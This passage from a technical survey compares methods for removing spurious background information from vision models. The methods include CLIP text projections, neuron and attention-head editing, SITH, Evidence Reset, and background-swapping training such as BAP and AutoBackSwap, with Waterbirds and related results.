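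Tests of the method covered 40 facial attributes and allowed an average loss of at most 3 points on the five other attributes most correlated with the target. The method stayed within this limit for 34 attributes, which a new neural network could then barely detect. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, stayed within it for 15. Linear methods, including LEACE, stayed within it more often but left 4 to 7 points of detectable information. Each test used only 300 images, and none measured whether a classifier relied less on a spurious feature.

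### Finding the direction with words

CLIP, a model trained to give photographs and their captions similar features, makes it possible to project out a background direction without any labelled images. In zero-shot classification, the features of a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" serve as the head's weights for that class. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, found background information in these weights. The landbird weights had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with descriptions of land and 0.66 with descriptions of water, while the waterbird weights had similarities of 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

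Their basic method puts the features of several background descriptions in the columns of a matrix A and multiplies each class's weights by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

A few phrases may describe a background badly, so a second version also uses pairs of descriptions that name the same bird on different backgrounds. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of such a pair and S is the set of pairs, the calibrated matrix is

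P* = P₀(I + (λ/|S|) Σ(zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The added factor shrinks directions along which the two descriptions differ, and λ sets how strongly. These within-class differences come from text, so they should contain little information about the bird. This may be why calibration helped so much on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.1% with P₀ and to 74.0% with P*. Average accuracy was 77.3% without projection, 83.6% with P₀ and 78.7% with P*. With a larger vision transformer, P* raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8% and left the average almost unchanged. A small network trained on labelled images had higher worst-group accuracy than P* on both models, at 83.7% with the ResNet-50 and 86.9% with the transformer.

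Chuang and colleagues edit only the text features, which does not change how the image features encode the background. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a projection that subtracts the leading directions of a set of text features from each image's features. The projection is meant to reduce a language-induced bias that leads vision-language models to describe things not in the picture, so it is not a test of background removal.

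### Removing neurons that respond to the background

The simplest projection removes one coordinate of the feature vector, which corresponds to v lying along that coordinate's axis. It works only if some coordinates, or neurons, encode mostly background. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested this on Waterbirds with three frozen backbones in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*.

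They first outlined the bird in every training image with segmentation software. For each neuron, they then estimated how much every pixel influenced its value, and scored the neuron by subtracting the average influence of background pixels from that of bird pixels. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the N highest-scoring neurons. As a control, they applied a random rotation to the features before scoring, which preserves all the information but mixes the neurons. The figures are worst-group accuracy.

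| Backbone | All neurons | Selected neurons | Same number after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% (N = 100) | not reported |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% (N = 350) | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 79.8% (N = 100) | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% (N = 700) | 89.2% |

For ResNet-50, a rotated selection of 300 neurons reached only 55.8%, and rotated selections did clearly worse at every size up to 250. Individual neurons in this network therefore separate bird from background to some extent. DINOv2 gained nothing from the selection. Keeping 100 neurons discarded useful information, and keeping 700 of its 768 removed almost nothing. Its neurons' scores were also closer together than ResNet-50's, and rotation made less difference. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that most DINOv2 neurons are probably neither purely background nor purely bird.

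Bird and background information could still be separated along other directions. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear encoder to split the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, using a training set resampled so that all four groups were equally common. A classifier trained on the bird part reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% with DINOv2 and 78.7% with ResNet-50. Classifiers trained directly on balanced backgrounds reached 94.6% and 82.9%, which they treat as a rough upper bound.

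Keeping only the 20 strongest directions of the original features lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3% for ResNet-50 and 80.6% for DINOv2. Doing the same with the bird part of the ResNet-50 features raised it from 78.7% to 81.7%. Keeping the strongest directions is therefore safer once most of the background has been removed.

### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Even perfect removal of a spurious feature can increase a model's error. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression in which the core features z determine both the label and the spurious feature s exactly. The spurious feature then adds no information, and deleting it leaves z intact. Deletion can still raise the error if there are fewer training examples than features, because many sets of weights then fit the data and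 the error depends on which set training produces. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the weights with the smallest sum of squares.

In one of their examples, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and a label of 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0, 0). With s, they are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which is equivalent to weights of (2, 2, −2) on z. Including s therefore corrects the weight on z₂ but moves the weight on z₃ from 0 to −2, further from its true value of 2. As a result, deleting s harms groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, deletion raises the error when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

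For the general condition, let θ be the true weights for the label, β the weights that produce s, and Π the projection onto directions that occur in the training data. The model that uses s gives it the weight

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

In the directions missing from training, the error of the model with s comes from θ − wβ, whereas the error of the model without s comes from θ. Deleting s raises the error exactly when θ − wβ produces a smaller mean squared error on the test data than θ does. This tends to happen when s relates to the label the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. Balancing the dataset so that s and the label are independent does not determine whether deleting s raises the error, because that also depends on how the core features vary.

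Khani and Liang found a similar trade-off in neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples. In one task, the network predicted whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was an input stating whether they wore earrings.

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
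| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal greatly improved accuracy for the rarest group but lowered it by 10.9 points for people who wore both. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another, as Li and colleagues found on UrbanCars. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as an input but kept earrings, accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

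Adding unlabelled images to the training data recovered most of the lost average accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that input on both those labels and the original ones. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, and its accuracy on the earrings-only group stayed at 58.7%.

How far the theory applies to background projection depends on the number of training images relative to the number of features. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, more than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 but fewer than the 7,392 of the RegNetY that Darbinyan and colleagues used. Only with the RegNetY are there too few images to cover every direction in the feature space on which a linear head is trained. In Khani and Liang's experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, removing the spurious feature also reduced accuracy less as they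 added training examples.

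## Editing the layers of a trained network

Some methods identify the parts of a trained network through which the background affects the prediction, and change only those parts. By comparison, projecting out a background direction changes only the final features, while retraining the encoder on images with changed backgrounds can alter every layer.

### Attention heads as terms in a sum

Vision transformers suit such edits because each layer adds its output to the tokens it receives instead of replacing them. By the end, the classification token equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added to it:

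final token = starting token + sum of attention outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs

An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, whose outputs also add up. One head adds this to the classification token:

α₀z₀W + α₁z₁W + α₂z₂W + …

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i. The attention weights αᵢ, which sum to 1, determine how much the head takes from each token, and the head's value-output matrix W determines what information it passes on.

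In CLIP, a final linear map projects the classification token into the feature space shared by images and text, so a class's zero-shot score is a sum of one term per attention head. In the earlier hypothetical example of a gull in a forest, a positive score means waterbird. If one head responds to shape and adds 2, and another responds to places and subtracts 3, the total is −1. Mean-ablation replaces the second head's term with its average over many images. If water and land scenes are equally common and have opposite effects, that average is 0 and the gull's score rises to 2.

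The sum counts only direct contributions. A head in an early layer also changes the tokens that later heads process, but those effects appear in the later heads' terms. The formula also assumes ordinary attention. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the formula does not apply directly to variants such as window attention.

### Removing whole heads

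Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this idea to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In the ViT-L model, mean-ablating every feed-forward contribution lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The attention layers before the last four also had little direct effect, which leaves 64 heads, 16 in each of the last four layers.

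Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each of these heads in words:

1. It collects the head's contributions for a large set of images.
2. It compares them with 3,498 written descriptions and picks the description whose match varies most from image to image.
3. It projects that description's direction out of the data and repeats the search, up to 60 times.

Some heads specialised. One head's top descriptions were all shapes, such as a semicircular arch and an oval. Another's were all places, including the Arizona desert and Seoul. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand, mean-ablated those that responded to locations, and measured zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

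| OpenCLIP model | Unedited | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The edit helped all three models, but by very different amounts. On ViT-L, it raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points. In the control, the best random removal of heads raised it by 10, so a rise in worst-group accuracy after removing heads is not in itself evidence that the heads encoded the background.

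Whole heads are also a coarse unit to edit. The top five descriptions of one ViT-L head include dogs, toddlers and a waterfront scene, so removing it to suppress water would also remove information about animals. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains that heads mix concepts because CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads. The paper therefore splits each head's contribution further, by neuron, in the ResNet version of CLIP.

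### Editing singular vectors inside a head

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), a method that splits each head by applying singular value decomposition to its value-output matrix W. As with the feature matrix, this writes W as a sum of terms σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ.

When a token z passes through the head, term j produces σⱼ⟨z, uⱼ⟩vⱼ. The vector uⱼ is the direction that the head detects in the token, vⱼ is the direction it adds to the output, and σⱼ is the strength of the connection. Setting σⱼ to zero removes that connection and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

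These singular values belong to a weight matrix, so they do not depend on any set of images, unlike those of the feature matrix. SITH also selects directions by what they appear to mean, not by their strength as the nuclear-norm penalties do.

SITH maps each output direction vⱼ into CLIP's shared space and approximates it as a weighted sum of five phrases from ConceptNet, a public database with about 1.35 million entries. The algorithm picks the phrases one at a time, favouring those that capture what the earlier phrases left unexplained and are similar to them in meaning. Without the preference for similar phrases, the descriptions fit the vectors well but were often incoherent. In the head that TextSpan had linked to geographic places, SITH assigned one vector the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

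The last four layers of ViT-L contain 4,096 such vectors, 64 for each head, which is too many to check by hand. Gentile and colleagues gave the phrases to the language model GPT-5-mini, which scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how strongly it relates to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular values of vectors that scored 3 or higher to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds changed as follows.

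| Edit to OpenCLIP ViT-L | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Location heads set to zero (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors set to zero (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random row, an average of five runs, shows that the choice of vectors matters. SITH's advantage over TextSpan is less certain. Gentile and colleagues reran TextSpan with the heads set to zero and it scored 68.0%, but the original version, which used mean-ablation, had scored 72.9%, more than SITH. Setting a head to zero also deletes the part of its output that is the same for every image, which can shift all the scores. The comparison therefore supports editing within heads when both methods use zeros, but does not show that SITH is the better repair overall.

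### What SITH needs to know and what it leaves behind

SITH requires no Waterbirds images, group labels or training, but someone must name the nuisance in advance, and CLIP's text features and the phrase database must be able to express it. "Background" and "location" meet both conditions, but the faint trace of a particular X-ray machine might meet neither. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but it uses the average features of a large image collection to correct for a systematic offset between CLIP's image and text features.

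The instruction to the language model also doesn't distinguish useful backgrounds from harmful ones. Removing the vectors for beaches and streets leaves the vision model with less information for tasks that require identifying the place.

After the edit, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is still 12 points below overall accuracy, compared with 26 points before. Several routes for the background remain open:

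- SITH leaves the feed-forward layers, the first 20 attention layers and all the attention weights unchanged.
- Earlier layers may already have mixed the scene into the tokens at the bird's position. A vector described as "seabird" could then pass on some of the water as well.
- Five phrases never describe a vector completely. Even with 50 phrases, the reconstructions remained imperfect, and they were less accurate in the earlier of the four layers.

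The same procedure worked much less well when Gentile and colleagues used it to make the model retrieve safe images and captions instead of violent or sexual ones. They set the most strongly related singular values to zero and moderately related ones to −1, which reverses their effect. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches with the correct safe image among the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. For unsafe image queries, the share with the correct safe caption rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Removing vectors whose descriptions match a concept therefore does not guarantee that the model will stop using it.

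### Switching off one feature in a circuit

SITH depends on CLIP's text features, which ordinary image classifiers lack. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) relies on human inspection instead. It addresses the problem that a single neuron can respond to more than one thing. In the neuron-selection experiments on DINOv2, for example, most neurons seemed to respond to both bird and background. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's token vectors using a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In a blind comparison, people found these features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer.

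The method then traces which features lead to a given answer. At the last layer, it selects the few features that contribute most to the class score. It then moves back one layer at a time, selecting the features that contribute most to those it has already chosen. It estimates each contribution by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the feature's activity and its median activity. The resulting chain, called a circuit, is small enough for a person to read.

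For a picture from ImageNet's "freight car" class, the circuit in an ordinary vision transformer combined features for containers, wheels and graffiti into a "freight car" feature. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but does not make something a freight car.

These circuits describe the network fairly well. In a test on 1,500 images, averaged over circuits of different sizes, the selected features alone recovered 94.1% of the ordinary vision transformer's original class score, while random sets of features recovered 30.2%. Switching off features in one layer of a circuit reduced the later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. The links between features therefore reflect real causal effects, although this gap is much smaller than the gap in class scores.

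The debiasing test used seven ImageNet classes known to have spurious features. For each class, the researchers examined the circuit of a single image, identified the spurious feature and switched it off. They then measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images that contained only the spurious feature.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over the seven classes |
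|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Spurious features switched off | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 91.7% |

SpuFix, an earlier method, analyses all the training images of each class, so getting close to its result from one image per class is impressive. With an AUC of 90.4%, an image with only the spurious feature still scores higher than an image of the real object in about one pair in ten. The accuracy column is a weak check for side effects, because seven classes make up only 0.7% of ImageNet's test images and a large loss within them would barely change the total.

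### How a cue leaves its original position

An edit that targets one region of the image raises a different problem, because information moves between positions as it passes through the layers. Wang and Lu measured this movement in classifiers fine-tuned on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They used the test described earlier, which replaces a cue's features with cue-free ones one layer at a time, and summarised each layer with two numbers.

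Locality is the share of the difference between the original and cue-free features that lies at the cue's original position. If the features at position u differ by a vector of length a(u), then

locality = sum of a(u) inside the cue's area / sum of a(u) over all positions

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the answer that the replacement undoes:

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − cue-free score)

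Suppose a fire hydrant beside a car raises the "urban car" score from 2 to 6. If replacing the hydrant's features at some layer lowers the score to 2.4, the replacement removes 3.6 of the 4 points the hydrant added, so withdrawability at that layer is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Here are invented values for three layers. The last column is withdrawability times one minus locality, which Evidence Reset will use.

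| Layer | Score after replacement | Withdrawability | Locality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Late | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

In the middle layer, most of the difference has spread beyond the hydrant, but replacing the hydrant's features still undoes most of its effect. In the late layer, the replacement undoes almost none of it. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in and say it begins at the first of three consecutive layers with a withdrawability of 0.2 or less.

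Across two datasets and two architectures, 86% to 93% of the tested cues locked in, at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network. When both changes occurred, locality fell first in 80% to 89% of cases. These figures cover only cues whose removal lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5.

Part of the effect follows from how Wang and Lu define the replacement, which never includes a vision transformer's classification token. If the head uses only that token, as in the standard design, withdrawability must be zero after the last layer, whatever the network has learned. The finding that lock-in usually begins well before the last layer is more informative.

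A ResNet-50's head averages the final features over all positions. If withdrawability is still 0.2 or less at that stage, at least 80% of the background's effect on the score comes through positions inside the bird's outline, so cropping or masking the final feature map would remove little of that effect.

The exact depth of lock-in depends on how it is tested. Enlarging the replaced area moved lock-in to later layers but did not eliminate it. When Wang and Lu used a different replacement background, lock-in for the same image shifted by a median of 11% of the network's depth, although images that locked in early with one background tended to do so with the other (rank correlation 0.79). Replacing random areas of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

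SITH edits layers 21 to 24 of a 24-layer network, past the median depth at which cues locked in. These late edits may still work, because lock-in limits the effect of editing a single position, and SITH suppresses a type of information at every position.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu's repair method, Evidence Reset, replaces the cue's features before lock-in, at a layer chosen separately for each image. Two small added networks perform the repair, while the classifier stays frozen.

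1. A selector receives the image and a mask that marks the cue. It predicts the best layer for the replacement, or predicts that none is needed.
2. At that layer, the method deletes the features inside the mask. A reset module fills the gap using the features around it.
3. The rest of the classifier runs as usual on the repaired features.

Training requires pairs of images, one with the cue and one without. The selector learns to predict which layer before lock-in has the highest value of withdrawability × (1 − locality). In the invented example, this is the middle layer. The reset module learns to reproduce the features and prediction from the cue-free image, as well as the correct label. After training, a new image needs only the mask, not a cue-free version.

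The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Method | Needed for a new image | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Image | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | Image | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing the cue from the image | Image and cue-free version | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | Image and mask | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | Image and mask | 93.8% | 77.3% |
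| Reset at the target layer | Image, mask and cue-free version | 94.8% | 79.1% |

The comparison with a fixed layer is the fairest because both methods use the same masks, training pairs and reset module. Choosing the layer for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars, with gains in all 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and random seed. It also brought the predictions closer to the cue-free ones. On Waterbirds, the remaining distance fell from 0.27 to 0.14, where 0 means identical to the cue-free prediction and 1 means no closer than before.

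A reset module's effect depends on when it is applied. Wang and Lu applied the same module at every layer, and its best worst-group accuracy before lock-in was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than its best afterwards, depending on the dataset and architecture.

Removing the cue from the image itself did worse, but the comparison is imperfect. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu "remove" a background by replacing it with one of the opposite type, so a waterbird on a lake ends up in a forest. The edited image therefore contains a misleading cue instead of none, which probably explains much of the fall in accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds, from 98.1% to 93.0%. Evidence Reset kept this accuracy at 97.2%.

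The reset module could also have helped by acting as a second classifier, since it has access to the bird's features and trains on the labels. But without the label loss, worst-group accuracy averaged over both datasets fell only from 85.6% to 84.9%, which counts against this explanation.

The method's main practical limitation is that it needs a mask. On Waterbirds, the background mask covers everything outside the bird, so it gives the method the bird's exact outline. Group DRO uses no such outline when classifying a new image. For an ordinary photograph, a person or another program would have to decide which object matters, outline it, and correctly guess which cue is spurious.

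About 6% of cues also became fixed before any usable layer, and the selector learns not to edit them. In images with several shortcuts, each reset acts on one cue unless the user combines the cues' masks. On UrbanCars, small co-occurring objects were harder to remove than backgrounds. When Wang and Lu evaluated each cue separately with the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% for backgrounds and 74.9% for the objects.

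## Training an encoder on changed backgrounds

Retraining the backbone on edited images requires masks only during training, whereas Evidence Reset requires one for every new image. The edited images show each object against many backgrounds, and training continues until the background has little effect on the features.

Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) uses images with changed backgrounds to train the image encoders (backbones) of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model that also matches images with captions. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) justify the method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* by measuring how these models combine an object with its background.

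### Are object and background embeddings additive?

An embedding here is an image's feature vector, scaled to length one. Zaazou and Thomas cut objects out of MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and pasted them onto pictures from Places365, a collection of scenes. For 300,000 of these composites, they compared the composite's embedding v_ab with the embeddings of the object alone, v_a, and the background alone, v_b:

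S = cosine similarity between v_ab and v_a + v_b

With ViT-B encoders, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. The paper concludes that models trained on images and captions encode a scene almost as the sum of its object and its background.

That conclusion needs a baseline, because a model's embeddings tend to point in similar directions whatever the images show. If every pair of embeddings has cosine similarity c, three unrelated images score

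S = 2c / √(2 + 2c)

For c = 0.7, this is 1.4/1.84, or 0.76. An encoder that completely ignored the background would give the composite the same embedding as the object alone, so S would be √((1 + c)/2), or 0.92, slightly above SigLIP 2's score.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured an average similarity of 0.47 between photographs in CLIP's vision transformer, which gives a baseline of 0.55. For DINOv2, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average of 0.298 between cluster centres, which gives a baseline of 0.37. The measured scores exceed these baselines by 0.27 for CLIP and 0.29 for DINOv2. The comparison is rough, because the images and model versions differ and a cluster centre is not a single image, but CLIP's higher score may mostly reflect how close together its embeddings are.

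Zaazou and Thomas also scored text encoders, using phrases such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" and the two parts of each phrase. For text, they report the similarity between the two parts, so the same formula gives a baseline for each model.

| Text model | Similarity of the parts | Baseline score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
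| SigLIP 2 ViT-B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, is almost perfectly additive. CLIP and SigLIP 2 clearly exceed their baselines, but by much less than Word2Vec does.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) avoids the baseline problem by subtracting the average embedding and equalising the variance of all directions. It then adds up one vector for each property of an image, such as shape, size and colour, and measures how much of the remaining variance the sum explains. The sum explained 40% to 60%, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, and the results were similar for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. The embeddings are therefore partly additive, and this does not seem to depend on training with captions.

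### Averaging the background away

BAP has two phases:

1. It pastes one object onto K random scenes, computes the composites' embeddings with the frozen original encoder, and averages them. The average, scaled to length one, is the object's anchor a.
2. It pastes the same object onto M random scenes and trains the encoder f to reproduce the anchor from each new composite x. The loss is 1 − cos(f(x), a).

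If embeddings are additive, the average in the first phase is the object's vector plus the average of K background vectors. Each background vector is a shared mean μ plus a random deviation with variance σ². If the deviations are independent, averaging reduces their variance to σ²/K but doesn't change μ.

Suppose a gull has an object value of 2 and a sparrow has −2, while a separate scene value is 4 for water and −2 for land. If both scenes are equally common, the scene value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. Averaging over ten composites reduces the variance to 0.9. As the number of composites grows, the gull's average approaches (2, 1) and the sparrow's approaches (−2, 1). The scene value is then nearly the same for both birds, so it does not help tell them apart.

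Zaazou and Thomas confirmed the 1/K decline on embeddings of backgrounds without objects. This does not test additivity, because any independent random samples would show the same decline. The method does not strictly need additivity, because averaging an object's embeddings over enough random scenes gives a vector that depends only on the object, whatever the encoder. With additivity, the leftover background term is also the same for every object.

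The number of scenes per anchor mattered less than expected from the derivation. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.1% with K = 1, 91.8% with K = 8 and 92.1% with K = 16. With K = 1, each anchor contains one arbitrary scene, but the encoder cannot predict that scene from a new composite unless it memorises the bird. Without memorising, it does best by producing the average anchor for birds that look alike, so the second phase also averages out backgrounds.

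### Results on Waterbirds

Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 cut-out birds from the photograph collection used to build Waterbirds, excluding every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. They used ten scenes per anchor and five per bird in the second phase, then froze the encoder and trained a linear head on the ordinary Waterbirds training images.

For their data-matched control, they used the same composites and computing budget, but trained the encoder with ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labels "waterbird" and "landbird". They again finished by training a linear head on the Waterbirds images. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Zero-shot classification uses no Waterbirds training images, so it has the same result for both versions of the dataset.

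| Encoder | Zero-shot | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untouched | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, data-matched control | not reported | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP, BAP | 72.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, untouched | 50.9% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, data-matched control | not reported | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2, BAP | 59.1% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With BAP, accuracy barely fell when birds on mismatched backgrounds were removed from the training set. The original CLIP encoder did worse with a head trained on Waterbirds-100% than without further training, because the new head learned to use the background.

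The difference between the two losses probably explains much of BAP's advantage over the control. Cross-entropy only requires that the current head not use the scene, so a new head trained on correlated images can use any scene information left in the features. BAP's loss penalises any movement away from the anchor's direction, whether or not a head would use it. Zaazou and Thomas measured this movement as the distance between a class's average embeddings on land and on water, divided by a measure of the spread around those averages. The value was 30.4 for untouched CLIP, 9.8 for the control and 2.2 for BAP.

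The size of BAP's advantage over the control depends on the starting weights. Across four sets of pretrained CLIP weights, the control's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP's stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. With OpenAI's original weights, BAP led by only 3.7 points, less than the standard deviation of its runs. BAP's more reliable benefit is therefore that its accuracy varies little with the starting weights.

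Zaazou and Thomas ran a similar test with cut-out men and women placed in kitchens and on construction sites. When gender matched the scene in every training image, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 5.3% without BAP, 64.6% for the control and 74.7% with BAP. Label errors probably limit the accuracy that any method can reach, because a larger CLIP model supplied the gender labels and people it classified with low confidence were deliberately included in the dataset.

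### Real photographs and random anchors

Waterbirds is an easy test for BAP because its training and test images both contain birds from the same collection, pasted onto scenes from Places365. CounterAnimal, a harder test, contains unedited photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. Zaazou and Thomas trained linear heads to tell apart the species within each of two pairs of similar birds, showing each species in only one kind of scene, then tested them mainly on photographs of each species in the other's kind of scene. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the unmodified encoders on both pairs. It also helped without a trained head, raising SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on bramblings and bulbuls, two kinds of songbird, from 36.3% to 56.7%.

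Zaazou and Thomas also tested BAP on vehicles in NICO++, another collection of real photographs. They trained the encoder on about 80,000 vehicle cut-outs, leaving out trucks and motorbikes. On a task where every training car stood on grass and every training truck on water, BAP raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points over unmodified CLIP features. The encoder had therefore learned something about vehicles in general, not only about the classes in its composites. The zero-shot gain on the same task was smaller, from 56.5% to 63.1%.

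To test whether the anchors matter, Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors at right angles and trained the encoder to map every waterbird to one and every landbird to the other. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but it fell to 11.7% on photographs of bramblings and bulbuls and to 7.1% on ptarmigans and prairie chickens. They conclude that mapping many scenes to one target suppresses the background, while the anchors preserve the knowledge needed for real photographs.

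The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion well for pasted images, but the second half is harder to judge because all four species in the CounterAnimal test are landbirds. Training with random anchors pushed all landbirds towards the same vector, which worked against telling these species apart. Average accuracy on the two pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the new heads relied on the scene. A separate random vector for each species would have been a fairer comparison.

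### Automated Background Swapping

A simpler approach is to train the classifier itself on swapped backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, call their version AutoBackSwap. It needs no outside collection of scenes, because it takes the backgrounds from the training images:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the object in a few hundred images. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 images in just over four hours.
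2. A small detector network learns from these grids and separates object from background in the rest of the training set.
3. An image-generation network fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the method pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, after rotating, resizing and shifting the object. The classifier learns from these composites with the ordinary loss.

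Choosing the new background at random makes the scene independent of the label, even if every original waterbird was on water. AutoBackSwap picks a class at random and then a background from an image of that class, so it needs no background labels. Drawing from all backgrounds instead worked almost as well.

Roder and Schweighofer started with pretrained ResNet-50 networks and trained them on Waterbirds, with and without the exceptions. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which also edits objects and backgrounds, uses exact outlines of all the birds.

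| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

With a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap reached 90.8% with exceptions and 89.8% without.

These scores are about as high as BAP's, although AutoBackSwap uses the same kind of loss as BAP's weaker control. AutoBackSwap differs from that control in its network, its composites and how its head is trained. The control's head was trained at the end on the original, correlated images, whereas AutoBackSwap keeps the head trained on composites. Cross-entropy on changed backgrounds can therefore work very well for one fixed task. BAP is more useful when people will later train new heads on correlated data, because it leaves less background information in the features.

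AutoBackSwap's results varied more on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scene. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6% across the dataset's six tests. On the test where ordinary training did best, AutoBackSwap scored 88.9%, slightly below ordinary training's 89.1%. On the test where ordinary training did worst, AutoBackSwap raised the score from 34.5% to 72.5%. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. All three datasets consist of pasted or generated images, so unlike BAP, AutoBackSwap lacks evidence from real photographs.

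### Errors in the masks

Both methods tolerate rough masks, but they tolerate different kinds of errors. Zaazou and Thomas deliberately damaged the bird masks for BAP and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100%.

| Mask | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Enlarged by 15 pixels | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Shrunk by 21 pixels | 90.5% | 90.9% |
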